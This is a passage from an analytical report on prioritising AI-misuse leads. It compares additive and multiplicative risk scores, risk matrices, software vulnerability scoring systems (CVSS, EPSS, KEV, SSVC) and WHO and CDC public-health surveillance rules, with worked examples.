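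Guru and colleagues decided against multiplying the criteria scores because a single zero would make the whole score zero. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user accidentally builds a working exploit that can spread by itself. The user has no harmful intent, so the product would be zero even though the exploit is dangerous. In their other example, an actor has clearly built malware but investigators have found no victim. Impact would score zero, so multiplying would hide a case that Anthropic wants to catch early.

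Both are good reasons to keep such cases on the list, but neither requires adding scores instead of multiplying them. The product is zero only if someone enters zero for an unknown value. If there is a 5% chance that the actor will use the malware and it would do 500 units of harm, the expected harm is 25 units, more than for any of the five leads. For the accidental exploit, the team needs to estimate the chance that anybody releases it, which is above zero whatever the user intended. Meta has used a formula that multiplies a post's severity by the sum of its predicted future views and a constant, so a harmful post with no predicted views still gets a score.

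A fairer defence of adding scores is that it limits the damage when busy people enter zeros. An error in one part of ARiES can change the total by at most 35 points, while a tenfold error in one factor makes a product ten times too large or too small.

But adding scores can rank a trivial, certain harm above an uncertain disaster, as it did with leads D and C. The point ranges in ARiES allow this too. A determined actor using an automated tool against a worthless target could get 35 + 35 + 0 = 70 points. An actor with unclear intent whose work could shut down a group of hospitals might get 5 + 20 + 30 = 55.

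This matters less for accounts that Anthropic has already investigated and banned, because the misuse was almost certainly real. Guru and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, and do not use it to predict whether an attack will succeed. ARiES therefore seems reasonable for deciding which kinds of behaviour need better detectors, but it is a poor model for ranking new leads, where *p* may be anywhere from 1% to 95%.

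### The trouble with risk matrices

Some organisations avoid formulas by using a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one axis and harm on the other. Cells are usually coloured green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved mathematically that these grids can rank risks badly. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

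Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof. Put probability and harm on scales from 0 to 1, and define risk as one multiplied by the other. Cox then asks for three modest properties:

- Every point in a red cell should have a higher risk than every point in a green cell.
- A small rise in probability and harm should not take a lead from green to red without passing through another colour.
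- Cells that contain equal risks should share a colour, at least where red and green are concerned.

Points of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, but the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so a curve through the middle of an edge runs through the cells on both sides of it. If one cell were red and the other green, some green points would lie above the curve and some red points below it, which would break the first requirement. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge. Together, the requirements allow only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours. The lowest row and column are green, the cell in the highest row and column is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

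All five leads would be green on this matrix if its harm axis ran in equal steps from 0 to 1,000 units. Leads A, C, D and E would fall in the lowest third for harm, and B would fall in the lowest third for probability. The colours can also rank leads in the wrong order. A lead with a 33% chance of 1,000 units of harm would be green and one with a 34% chance of 340 units would be yellow, although the green lead has nearly three times the expected harm.

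Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when severe risks tend to be unlikely. For example, a two-by-two matrix might divide probability and harm at one half, with the two adding up to 0.75 for every lead. A lead with probability 0.4 and harm 0.35 is rated "low" and has a risk of 0.14, while one with probability 0.7 and harm 0.05 is rated "medium" and has a risk of 0.035. Every "medium" lead here has a lower risk than every "low" one. Misuse leads may well follow a similar pattern, since minor scams are common and easy to confirm, while signs of a catastrophe are rare and usually ambiguous.

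Many risk matrices in use don't even meet Cox's requirements. Most of the oil-industry papers reviewed in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, had matrices with inconsistently coloured cells, and in some, red cells were less risky than yellow ones.

Levine (2012) replied in *Improving risk matrices* that logarithmic axes fix part of the problem. If each band covers a factor of ten, lead B lands highest, C and E share a cell, A is one column below them and D is two below. This nearly matches the order by expected harm, but C and E get the same rating even though C's expected harm is more than three times as large. Logarithmic axes can't remove the errors at the edges of cells.

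Risk matrices help only if people can read them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments on flood risks with 2,699 participants. Matrices were not always easier to understand than a short paragraph of text. Participants did better when the labels showed how fast the values grew, with 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. Even with a redesigned matrix, they got only 11 of 18 comparison questions right, according to *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, which ran the study.

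Another defence is that a matrix gets people in a meeting to discuss their assumptions, which may be more useful than the colours. A misuse team could use one for that purpose. But if the team has already estimated *p* and *H*, rounding them into three bands before ranking only loses information.

### Worst case or expected harm

Some people would put lead B first regardless of its score, because it is the only lead that could kill thousands. The best argument for ranking by worst case is that averaging works when similar decisions are repeated many times. If a team misjudges 50 romance scams, its errors will partly cancel out and it can learn from them, but it can't learn from a pandemic in time to prevent it. The probabilities of rare disasters are also the least reliable numbers on the list, so a ranking that depends on them may be wrong even if it is precise.

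The best argument against ranking by worst case is that a worst case stays the same however unlikely it becomes. If lead B's probability were one in a million, it would still rank first by worst case, but 40 hours of work would avert only 0.0003 units of expected harm. Ranking by expected harm still accounts for catastrophes. Lead B ties for first on *p* × *H* even though it has only a 1% chance of being real.

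People seem to give more weight to how bad an outcome could be than to how likely it is. When Sutherland and colleagues asked people to choose between reducing a flood's likelihood and reducing its impact at the same cost, they tended to choose the impact. As a compromise, the UK government's National Risk Register describes a reasonable worst case for each risk and then rates how likely that scenario is, so an extreme but far-fetched outcome doesn't decide the ranking.

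Research on social media suggests that ranking by expected harm can give extreme cases too much weight. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) studies how platforms order posts for human review. One existing rule multiplies the chance that a post breaks the platform's rules by the number of views it is likely to get in future. This can favour posts that might go extremely viral but probably break no rule. The researchers, two of whom work at Meta, capped the predicted future views. In simulations with real YouTube view histories and invented probabilities of rule-breaking, the cap prevented the same number of harmful views with 11% to 20% fewer reviews.

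The cap works because reviewers can wait. If a post starts to spread, it moves up the queue and someone removes it before most of the damage is done. The same reasoning applies to lead D, because the team can watch whether a broadcaster picks up the network's stories. It doesn't apply to lead B, where the next sign of trouble might be people falling ill. The case for giving extra weight to the worst outcome is therefore strongest when the harm would arrive all at once and without further warning.

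A formula can't determine how much extra weight a lead should get. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) recommends combining simple quantitative models with review by managers. A misuse team could rank leads by harm averted per hour and let a manager move a lead to the top, provided the manager writes down the reason.

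## Ranking a long list on a fixed budget: software vulnerability scoring

Misuse teams seldom learn what happened to the leads they didn't investigate, so they can't easily tell whether they ranked their leads well. Software security teams can tell more easily because they have a public catalogue of flaws, several competing scores for each flaw, and a list of flaws that attackers have used. They also have far more flaws than they can fix, so researchers can test how well each score works when a team has time for only a small part of the list.

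### The catalogue of flaws

The catalogue is called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and security staff call each entry a CVE. Someone who finds a flaw reports it to one of about 500 organisations, including software makers and national security centres, that can issue identifiers. The organisation reserves a number, confirms the flaw and publishes a record of the products it affects. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) reports an average of 212 new CVEs a day, growing by about 21% a year. Attackers only ever exploit a fraction of them.

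One of these flaws, CVE-2025-14847, is in the database software MongoDB. It is nicknamed MongoBleed because it lets an attacker read leftover data from the server's memory by sending a malformed message, without logging in. The four main ranking systems treat it quite differently.

### CVSS: how severe the flaw is

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Its base score assumes a "reasonable worst case", according to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*. FIRST is the association of security teams that maintains the standard. An analyst picks an answer to each of a few questions about the flaw, and every answer has a fixed weight. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the version 3 formulas, which give this result for MongoBleed:

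- **Exploitability** is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The four weights mean that the attack works over a network, needs no special conditions, needs no login and needs no action by a victim.
- **Impact** is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 3.60. The attacker can read confidential data (0.56) but can't change data (0) or shut the server down (0).
- **The base score** is 3.89 + 3.60 = 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5, or "High".

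If the attacker could also change data and shut the server down, the impact would be 5.87 and the score 9.8. Thousands of flaws have those same answers, and they all score 9.8, whatever the software.

CVSS doesn't measure whether attackers are interested in a flaw. Its scores also depend on who assigns them. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional users who rated the same flaws differently from one another and from their own earlier ratings.

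### EPSS: how likely attackers are to use it

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also run by FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model recalculates the estimate every day from information such as the flaw's age, the software's maker, public attack code and past attacks. The estimate does not reflect how much damage an attack would do.

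Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, which trains the model, improved its detection of attack code and adjusted the probabilities to match observed attacks more closely. The new version also uses a modified form of Akhoundali and colleagues' measure of how popular each flaw's attack code is on GitHub. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, where a random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.

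The best argument for EPSS is how much work it saves. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), a team that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would fix 58.1% of all CVEs and cover 82.1% of the exploited ones. With EPSS version 3, it could get the same coverage by fixing 7.3% of all CVEs.

The 30-day window makes many flaws look safer than they are. Hellsten and colleagues converted the scores to a full year by assuming that the 30-day probability stays constant, which they admit is naive. Under that assumption, a flaw with a 3% chance of exploitation in 30 days has about a 31% chance over a year (1 − 0.97^(365/30)).

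### KEV: what attackers have already used

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which federal civilian agencies have to fix by a deadline, usually three weeks after listing. CISA added MongoBleed on 29 December 2025 and gave agencies until 19 January to fix it.

Beardsley, who used to run the list, writes in *KEVology* that a flaw must meet four conditions to be added. It needs a CVE number, a reasonable way to fix or contain it, evidence of real attacks, and some relevance to federal interests. Requiring a fix or a way to contain the flaw keeps out some serious ones. BlackLotus, an exploited Windows flaw, was still missing in January 2026 because agencies had no simple remedy.

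CISA's list is reliable but short. Akhoundali and colleagues counted 1,513 entries in it and 4,599 in a broader list from the security company VulnCheck, which doesn't require vulnerabilities to have a fix or be relevant to the US government.

Only 32% of the 1,488 flaws on the list in mid-January 2026 gave an attacker an immediate way into a network. Beardsley advises organisations outside the federal government not to treat all entries as equally urgent.

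### SSVC: what to do about it

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree, like the one for misuse leads in the previous section. It produces an action instead of a number. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes a version with four possible results. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner and telling supervisors. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible with senior managers involved.

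| Question | Answer for MongoBleed |
|---|---|
| Are attackers using it? | Yes, CISA has confirmed attacks |
| Could they automate the attack? | Yes, because it needs no login and no action by a victim |
| How much control would they gain? | Partial, because they can read some data but not take over the server |
| How much would the owner's work and the public's well-being suffer? | Depends on who runs the server |

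A photography club would answer "low" to the last question and get "Attend", while a hospital that keeps patient records in MongoDB would answer "high" and get "Act". With no attacks and no public attack code, the club would have got "Track" and the hospital "Attend".

The SSVC decision tree takes account of who runs the server, whereas a CVSS base score, an EPSS score and a KEV listing are the same for everyone. CVSS also has optional environmental metrics, which adjust the base score to the system's importance to its owner. Each organisation has to work those out for itself, just as someone in each organisation has to answer the last question in the SSVC tree.

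### How far the systems disagree

MongoBleed had a high CVSS score and a place on the KEV list while its EPSS score was close to zero. Disagreements like this are normal. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, another measure of how likely attackers are to use a flaw, on 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024. Only five flaws ranked in the top 100 under all four systems. CVSS put more than half the flaws in its three highest bands, while EPSS put only four there.

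Hellsten and colleagues found similar disagreement in a reconstruction of the power-grid network that hackers attacked in Ukraine in 2015. SSVC put 621 of the 659 flaw records in "Track" and only two in "Act", so it hardly ranked them.

The systems disagree mainly because they measure different things. Ranking the five example leads by harm alone, roughly as CVSS does, gives B, C, E, A, D. Ranking them by probability alone, as EPSS does, gives D, A, E, C, B, the exact reverse. A list restricted to confirmed cases, like KEV, would probably contain only A and D, the two leads with the least expected harm.

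The scores can be combined, but only with a formula that makes sense. Hellsten and colleagues suggest multiplying the CVSS score by a number for the SSVC label and by one plus the EPSS probability. Because that last factor only ranges from 1 to 2, a flaw that attackers are certain to use would score at most twice as high as an otherwise identical one that they are certain to ignore. The researchers describe the formula as an unvalidated rule of thumb. Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging the scores and suggest that each organisation interpret them using what it knows about its own systems.

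### Testing the scores on a fixed budget

To find out which score is more useful, researchers need to follow each one for the same amount of work and count the dangerous flaws they find, because comparing the scores with each other can't show this. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran this test in November with CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025.

They reconstructed each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores as of 30 days after publication and removed flaws already on the KEV list, which left 38,368. They then took the top 5% under each system and checked which flaws CISA added to KEV in the following 180 days. They repeated the test on flaws from the first three months of 2026.

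| | 2025 flaws | Early 2026 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list (5%) | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that CISA later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, in the CVSS top 5% | 5 | 4 |
| In the EPSS top 5% | 16 | 3 |
| In neither | 21 | 6 |
| CVSS places that the tie-break decided | 1,678 | 589 |
| Later-exploited flaws CVSS could have found with other tie-breaks | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |

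A random 5% of the 2025 flaws would have included two of the 40 on average, so both scores beat chance, and EPSS did so easily. But more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were on neither score's list. Doubling the budget to 10% raised the EPSS total only from 16 to 20.

The CVSS result depends heavily on how ties are broken. In 2025, 241 flaws scored above 9.8, which left 1,678 places for the 3,743 that scored exactly 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places with the flaws published earliest. A random choice would have found 5.7 of the 40 on average, and the best possible choice would have found nine, so EPSS was ahead however the ties were broken.

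In early 2026 the tie-break could change which system came first. All the places for tied flaws went to those published by 11 February, so a flaw published on 11 March was left out, although it had the same score and attackers later exploited it. If ties had been broken at random, CVSS would have found 2.6 of the 11 exploited flaws on average, slightly fewer than the three that EPSS found. Eleven exploited flaws are too few to show that either score is better.

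Both tests used version 4 of EPSS, so they don't show how well version 5 would do. They also counted a flaw as exploited only if CISA had listed it, which misses attacks that CISA didn't know about or that didn't meet its conditions. Each test ranked several months of flaws together, whereas a real team would have to choose from whatever had arrived that week.

### How often the warning came first

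Other researchers have looked back at flaws on the KEV list to see whether EPSS gave any warning before CISA confirmed the attacks. Koscinski and colleagues checked 1,226 of them. In *The KEV gap* (2026), Kjoelen, the chief information security officer at the security company Barracuda, checked the 740 that CISA had added since the start of 2023. SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025) covers the 245 additions from 2025.

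| Study | Flaws with an early warning | Flaws without a score |
|---|---|---|
| Koscinski and colleagues | 19.9% reached a probability of 50% before listing | 22.4% |
| Kjoelen | 19% reached 10% before listing | Not reported separately |
| SCADA StrangeLove | About a fifth were at 10% or more | About 17% |

In Kjoelen's data, 57% of the flaws reached an EPSS probability of 10% only after CISA had listed them, and 23% never reached it. He suggests that the listings themselves partly raised the scores, because a KEV listing is one of the model's inputs. When EPSS did give an early warning, it came 201 days ahead on average.

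The 50% threshold that Koscinski and colleagues used is a harsh test of EPSS. Most flaws are never exploited, so a good forecaster should rarely give one a 50% chance. If ten flaws each have a 10% chance and attackers exploit one of them, the forecast was right. A team with a fixed budget needs exploited flaws to rank above the others, so the comparison by Martinuz and Ceravolo is fairer to EPSS.

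Some attacks were also impossible to predict from a catalogue. CISA listed nearly half of the newer flaws in Kjoelen's data within a week of publication, which suggests that attackers were using them before they were in the catalogue. Martinuz and Ceravolo removed 92 flaws from their 2025 data because CISA had already listed them by day 30, which left 40 to find.

These results don't necessarily contradict the claim that EPSS can cover 82% of exploited flaws with little work. That test included flaws of all ages, many with a long record of attacks, while the KEV studies looked at each flaw before CISA had confirmed any attacks on it. EPSS is good at finding flaws that attackers exploit widely and visibly, but much weaker on new flaws and on quiet attacks against a few targets. Akhoundali and colleagues add that EPSS data probably favour attacks over a network, because attacks that need physical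 proximity are harder to detect.

### The database that stopped analysing everything

A CVE record on its own often lacks the details a team needs to rank the flaw. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to add a severity score and a list of affected products for every flaw in its National Vulnerability Database. It stopped trying to cover every flaw on 15 April 2026.

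NIST (2026) reported that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Its staff analysed almost 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Akhoundali and colleagues found 28,394 flaws awaiting analysis that February.

NIST now gives priority to three groups, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* sets out in full:

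- flaws on the KEV list
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", such as operating systems, web browsers, login systems and backup tools

NIST still lists everything else, but labels it "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule it for analysis. It moved the whole backlog from before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category and will look at those flaws again only if it has time. No KEV flaws were in the backlog, because NIST had always analysed those first. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw had provided one.

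NIST admits that its criteria may miss high-impact flaws, and invites people to request an analysis by email. Help Net Security pointed out that nobody knows how quickly NIST will handle those requests. Akhoundali and colleagues note that a flaw given low priority for analysis may still be harmful.

The new rules are hardest on new flaws in specialised products. If the product isn't critical and the government doesn't use it, a flaw gets priority only after CISA confirms that attackers have used it. A factory that runs the product may need the analysis just as much as a government department would.

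The change also makes everyone more dependent on scores from other organisations, often the software's own makers. Martinuz and Ceravolo found that CVSS already relied on these outside scores. When they removed scores that NIST hadn't assigned, the number of later-exploited flaws that CVSS identified fell from five to one in 2025 and from four to none in early 2026.

Still, ranking openly is better than pretending to analyse everything. NIST already had a backlog of more than 28,000 unanalysed flaws. Now users can see which ones it has set aside and ask for an exception.

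### What happens to weak early signals

All four systems need something that a new threat may not have. CVSS needs no evidence of attacks, so it can rate a flaw on its first day, but the flaw has to be in the catalogue and somebody has to score it. EPSS needs a catalogue entry and is trained on past attacks. KEV needs confirmed exploitation and a remedy. SSVC can assign a flaw some urgency before any attack, but usually less than it would afterwards.

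Some flaws never reach the catalogue or reach it late. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 public flaws with no published CVE record, so tools that rely on the catalogue couldn't detect them. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a report's forecast that this gap will grow. AI tools can now write small single-use programs, and many of the flaws in those programs may never get a CVE number.

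SCADA StrangeLove points out that a missing score has the same effect in practice as a low one. A team that fixes everything above an EPSS threshold will skip a flaw with no score, even though nobody has judged it safe.

Gordeychik (2026), in *UPS Meets Patch Queues*, tried to use weak signals directly. His method moves a flaw from "Radar" to "Watch", "Track", "Prepare" and finally "Urgent Patch" as dated evidence arrives, such as a warning from the maker or working attack code. A flaw drops back a stage only if the organisation explicitly decides to move it. News or social media attention alone can't move a flaw past "Track".

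He simulated an organisation that could fix 10, 20 or 40 flaws a week, and tested it on the 245 flaws that CISA added to KEV in 2025. The organisation had fixed 35% to 53% of them by the day CISA listed them, depending on its capacity and how early it started work. But starting earlier meant working on many more flaws that never reached the list.

| Work starts at | Flaws accepted for work | Flaws accepted for each one on the KEV list |
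|---|---|---|
| "Watch" | 1,388 | 7.7 |
| "Track" | 551 | 2.7 |
| "Prepare" | 520 | 2.6 |

The true waste is probably smaller, because attackers may have used some flaws that CISA didn't list. The simulation also assumes that the organisation uses all the affected products and that every fix takes equally long.

Gordeychik also checked 888 flaws that VulnCheck added to its own list in 2025. Before VulnCheck listed them, only 45% had public signs strong enough to reach "Watch", the lowest working stage, and 19% had reached "Prepare".

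### What misuse teams can copy

The most useful thing to copy from software security would be its shared catalogue of flaws, but misuse patterns don't have one. Two security companies discussing CVE-2025-14847 know they mean the same flaw. When a partner sends a misuse team a tip about a new fraud method, as in lead E, the team has to work out whether it has seen that method before under another name. Fraudsters can also change a script overnight, whereas a software flaw stays the same until someone fixes it.

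Misuse teams can't currently build an equivalent of EPSS. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of around 12,000 flaws exploited every month, while OpenAI had reported 61 disrupted operations in total by June 2026. That is far too few to train a similar model, and the sample is biased because investigators chose which cases to pursue. Several companies could pool their cases, but they would first need to agree on what counts as the same pattern.

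A shared list of confirmed misuse patterns, like CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, is more realistic. It would help teams that had not yet seen a pattern, but not the first team to encounter it. AI companies should drop CISA's requirement that each entry have a remedy, because other companies would especially want to know about a pattern that nobody can yet stop.

SSVC transfers well to misuse threats because it needs no past data. But a misuse team should ask about severity before it asks about confirmed harm. Otherwise most new threats would end up in the lowest category, as 621 of the 659 records did in the power-grid study. Teams that use a language model to answer the questions should check its answers before relying on them. *FORGE* (2026) cites a study in which models consistently overestimated SSVC values and agreed poorly with experts.

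Anthropic's ARiES scores AI misuse by banned accounts from 0 to 100, in the style of CVSS. Both systems add up ratings for how easy the harm is and how bad it would be, rely on expert judgement, and give little indication of how likely the harm is. Researchers could test CVSS because CISA publishes a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Testing ARiES the same way would require records of the damage that accounts went on to cause, which misuse teams rarely have.

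Any misuse team can fix the problem of tied scores immediately. CVSS has only 101 possible values, as does a scale from 0 to 100 in whole points, so many leads can share a score. If 60 leads share the top score and the team has time for 20, the tie-break determines which 20 it investigates. Taking the oldest first would put the newest threats last. Harm averted per hour is a better tie-break, and the team should write down whichever rule it uses.

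A team can use Gordeychik's stages without a catalogue or past data. It might move lead E to "Watch" after the partner's tip, to "Track" after someone advertises the method on a criminal forum, and to "Prepare" after the first confirmed victim. The team would record the date and the evidence for each move.

The team would also have to decide how many false leads to accept for each real one. Suppose the ratios from Gordeychik's simulation applied to misuse and each check took two hours. Starting at "Watch" would take about 15 hours per real case, and starting at "Prepare" about five. The team could instead spend the extra ten hours on a lead like C, which would avert roughly one unit of harm. Starting at "Watch" would still be worthwhile for catching a case like C early, since an investigation would avert 30 units if the lead were real. It would not be worthwhile for a romance scam like A,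 where a full investigation would avert only one.

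## Fast checks and automatic alarms: public health surveillance

Public health officials often start with much less information than software security teams, who rank flaws that already have a name and a number. The officials may have only a local news story about several unexplained deaths in one town. They can't yet tell how severe the disease is or how many people have it, so they first check whether the story is true. They also use fixed rules and statistical tests to pick out the reports that need attention, and they time each step to find delays. Misuse teams could copy much of this, although some of it depends on clinics and laboratories.

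### How health agencies sort early reports

Indicator-based surveillance means counting known illnesses, such as the number of flu patients that clinics see each week. Event-based surveillance means looking for anything unusual in news stories, social media, official bulletins and calls from doctors. New diseases tend to show up in event-based surveillance, because nobody is counting them yet. The work has five steps:

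1. Staff collect reports that might point to a threat.
2. They sort the reports and discard duplicates, old news and anything without wider importance.
3. They ask the government concerned to verify what is left.
4. They assess how far a verified event could spread, how much harm it could do and whether the country can cope.
5. They respond, which may only mean continuing to watch.

Much of the collecting is automatic. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system that gathers public information from around the world. More than 110 countries and about 30 organisations use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. The EIOS team reported in its newsletter that version 2.0, launched in October 2025, added AI functions and new data sources.

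Two of WHO's regional offices have published figures for their own work. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which serves as WHO's office for the Americas, gives its figures on its page *Epidemic Intelligence*, and the figures for Europe are in WHO's *Public health in action* (2026).

| | Americas, 2024 | Europe, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items screened | Over 2 million | 224,000 |
| Potential signals | 1,418 | Not given |
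| Events recorded | 150 | 116 "major" events |
| Events that proved real or needed action | 92 substantiated | 70 needed an immediate response |

In the Americas, only about one item in 1,400 became a potential signal. That left staff with about four signals a day, close to the five or so potential cases that AI agents leave for Albert Zhang at OpenAI each morning. Nearly all the discarding happens at the sorting step, which takes the least work per item. The figures don't show how many real outbreaks staff discarded there. Governments report some events directly, so not all of the 150 events came from the 1,418 signals.

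Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, WHO must ask a government to confirm an unofficial report before acting on it. The government must send a first reply within 24 hours, with whatever information it has. If it turns down WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

PAHO may drop a report, keep monitoring it, help the country, warn other countries, or escalate it so that WHO's head can decide whether to declare an emergency. Separating dropped reports from monitored ones is useful for a misuse team too, because a lead that nobody has disproved should stay under review.

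### Annex 2: what a government must report

Governments must also decide which of their own outbreaks to report to WHO. Annex 2 of the Regulations gives them a rule for this. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) sets out the rule with its latest changes.

A government must always report a case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS. One case is enough. For other events that might cause international concern, officials answer four questions:

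- Could the event do serious harm to public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a real chance that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a real chance that countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A yes to any of a question's sub-questions makes the answer to that question yes. An event can count as serious before many cases have been found, and it counts as unusual if its cause is unknown.

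A cruise ship outbreak in 2026 shows how the rule works. On 2 May the United Kingdom notified WHO of a cluster of severe respiratory illness aboard a Dutch-flagged ship in the Atlantic. The four answers follow fairly easily from the case histories in WHO (2026).

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serious? | Yes | Two people had died and a third was critically ill, out of 147 on board |
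| Unusual? | Yes | Doctors had not diagnosed the illness when the cluster came to light |
| International spread? | Yes | The ship carried 23 nationalities, and one passenger had flown to Johannesburg and died there |
| Travel or trade restrictions? | Unclear | Ports might have turned the ship away, though WHO advised against restrictions |

The answers would have been the same whatever the laboratory found. Doctors in South Africa had tested a patient for many respiratory infections without finding the cause. On the day of the notification, a further test identified hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. WHO rated the risk to the global population as low. WHO (2026) reported 13 cases, including three deaths, by 2 July.

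The notification was still worth making. Some passengers had left the ship earlier at Saint Helena, so the Dutch authorities and the ship's operator alerted 12 countries, which led to the discovery of a case in Zurich on 6 May. But the first passenger had died on 11 April, three weeks before the notification, and nobody had tested him for infections. One death on a cruise ship is not remarkable, so officials could apply the rule only after somebody had connected him to the others.

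### The amendments in force since 2025

The amended Regulations took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Annex 2's list of events that officials must put through the four questions now specifically mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared.

The amendments also created a level of alarm above a "public health emergency of international concern", called a "pandemic emergency". To declare one, WHO's Director-General must find that a communicable disease has spread widely across countries, is overwhelming health systems and is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so, and that it needs a rapid and coordinated international response. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explains that the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and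 Uganda was declared an international emergency in May 2026, but not a pandemic emergency. Having two levels lets officials call for help without implying that the whole world is in danger.

### The same rule for misuse leads

A misuse team could use a version of Annex 2 to decide which leads get a first look. Its always-check list might include signs of an attempt to build a weapon that could kill many people, which would cover lead B. For other leads, the questions about seriousness, novelty and spread need little change. The question about trade restrictions concerns the damage other people may do by overreacting, so the team could instead ask whether outsiders might act rashly on incomplete information.

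| Lead | Serious if real? | Unusual? | Could spread? | Might others overreact? | First look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: romance scam | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| B: pathogen questions | – | – | – | – | Yes, always |
| C: AI agents attacking networks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, owners might shut down systems | Yes |
| D: influence network | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| E: tip about a new fraud method | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

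Leads B, C and E go forward, as they did under the earlier decision tree. That tree required an estimate of the harm, but here lead E qualifies while its harm is still unknown.

The question about spread is the weak point because almost anything on the internet could spread. Every lead in the table therefore gets a yes and needs only one more to qualify. The team could make the question stricter by requiring evidence that a second actor or a second company's service is involved. Lead E would still qualify because the tip came from a partner, and so would lead C, which has two other yes answers. The rule also leaves out the probability that a lead is real, and the team would still need to rank the leads it chooses to check.

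### Scoring a threat that has not happened yet

Some of the most worrying viruses infect animals and have never spread from person to person. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) scores them with its *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool*. Experts separately consider emergence, the risk that a virus will gain the ability to spread between people, and impact, the harm it could do to public health if that happened.

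CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* (2024) shows the full risk calculation for an H5N1 bird flu virus from a person in Texas exposed to infected cattle. Experts from six government bodies scored ten elements from 1 to 10, each scoring one to five elements in their own field. CDC averaged the scores for each element, multiplied each average by a fixed weight and added up the results. It used the same elements but different weights for the tool's two questions, which cover the virus's potential to emerge as a pandemic strain and its potential impact on public health.

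| Element | Average score | Weight for emergence | Weight for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections so far | 4.75 | 0.2929 | 0.1429 |
| Transmission in laboratory animals | 7.00 | 0.1929 | 0.0336 |
| Ability to bind to human cells | 3.00 | 0.1429 | 0.0646 |
| Lack of immunity in the population | 9.14 | 0.1096 | 0.1929 |
| Infections in animals | 7.00 | 0.0846 | 0.0100 |
| Genetic changes | 6.50 | 0.0646 | 0.0479 |
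| Difference from the viruses that vaccines target | 4.71 | 0.0479 | 0.0846 |
| Geographic range in animals | 6.17 | 0.0336 | 0.0211 |
| Severity of disease | 6.71 | 0.0211 | 0.2929 |
| Lack of effective antiviral drugs | 3.40 | 0.0100 | 0.1096 |
| **Weighted total** | | **5.79** | **6.12** |

Human infections, for example, add 4.75 × 0.2929 = 1.39 to the emergence score. Both totals fall in the "moderate" band (4.0 to 7.9). Two more H5N1 viruses scored in 2025 were also moderate, according to *US CDC results of influenza risk* (2025).

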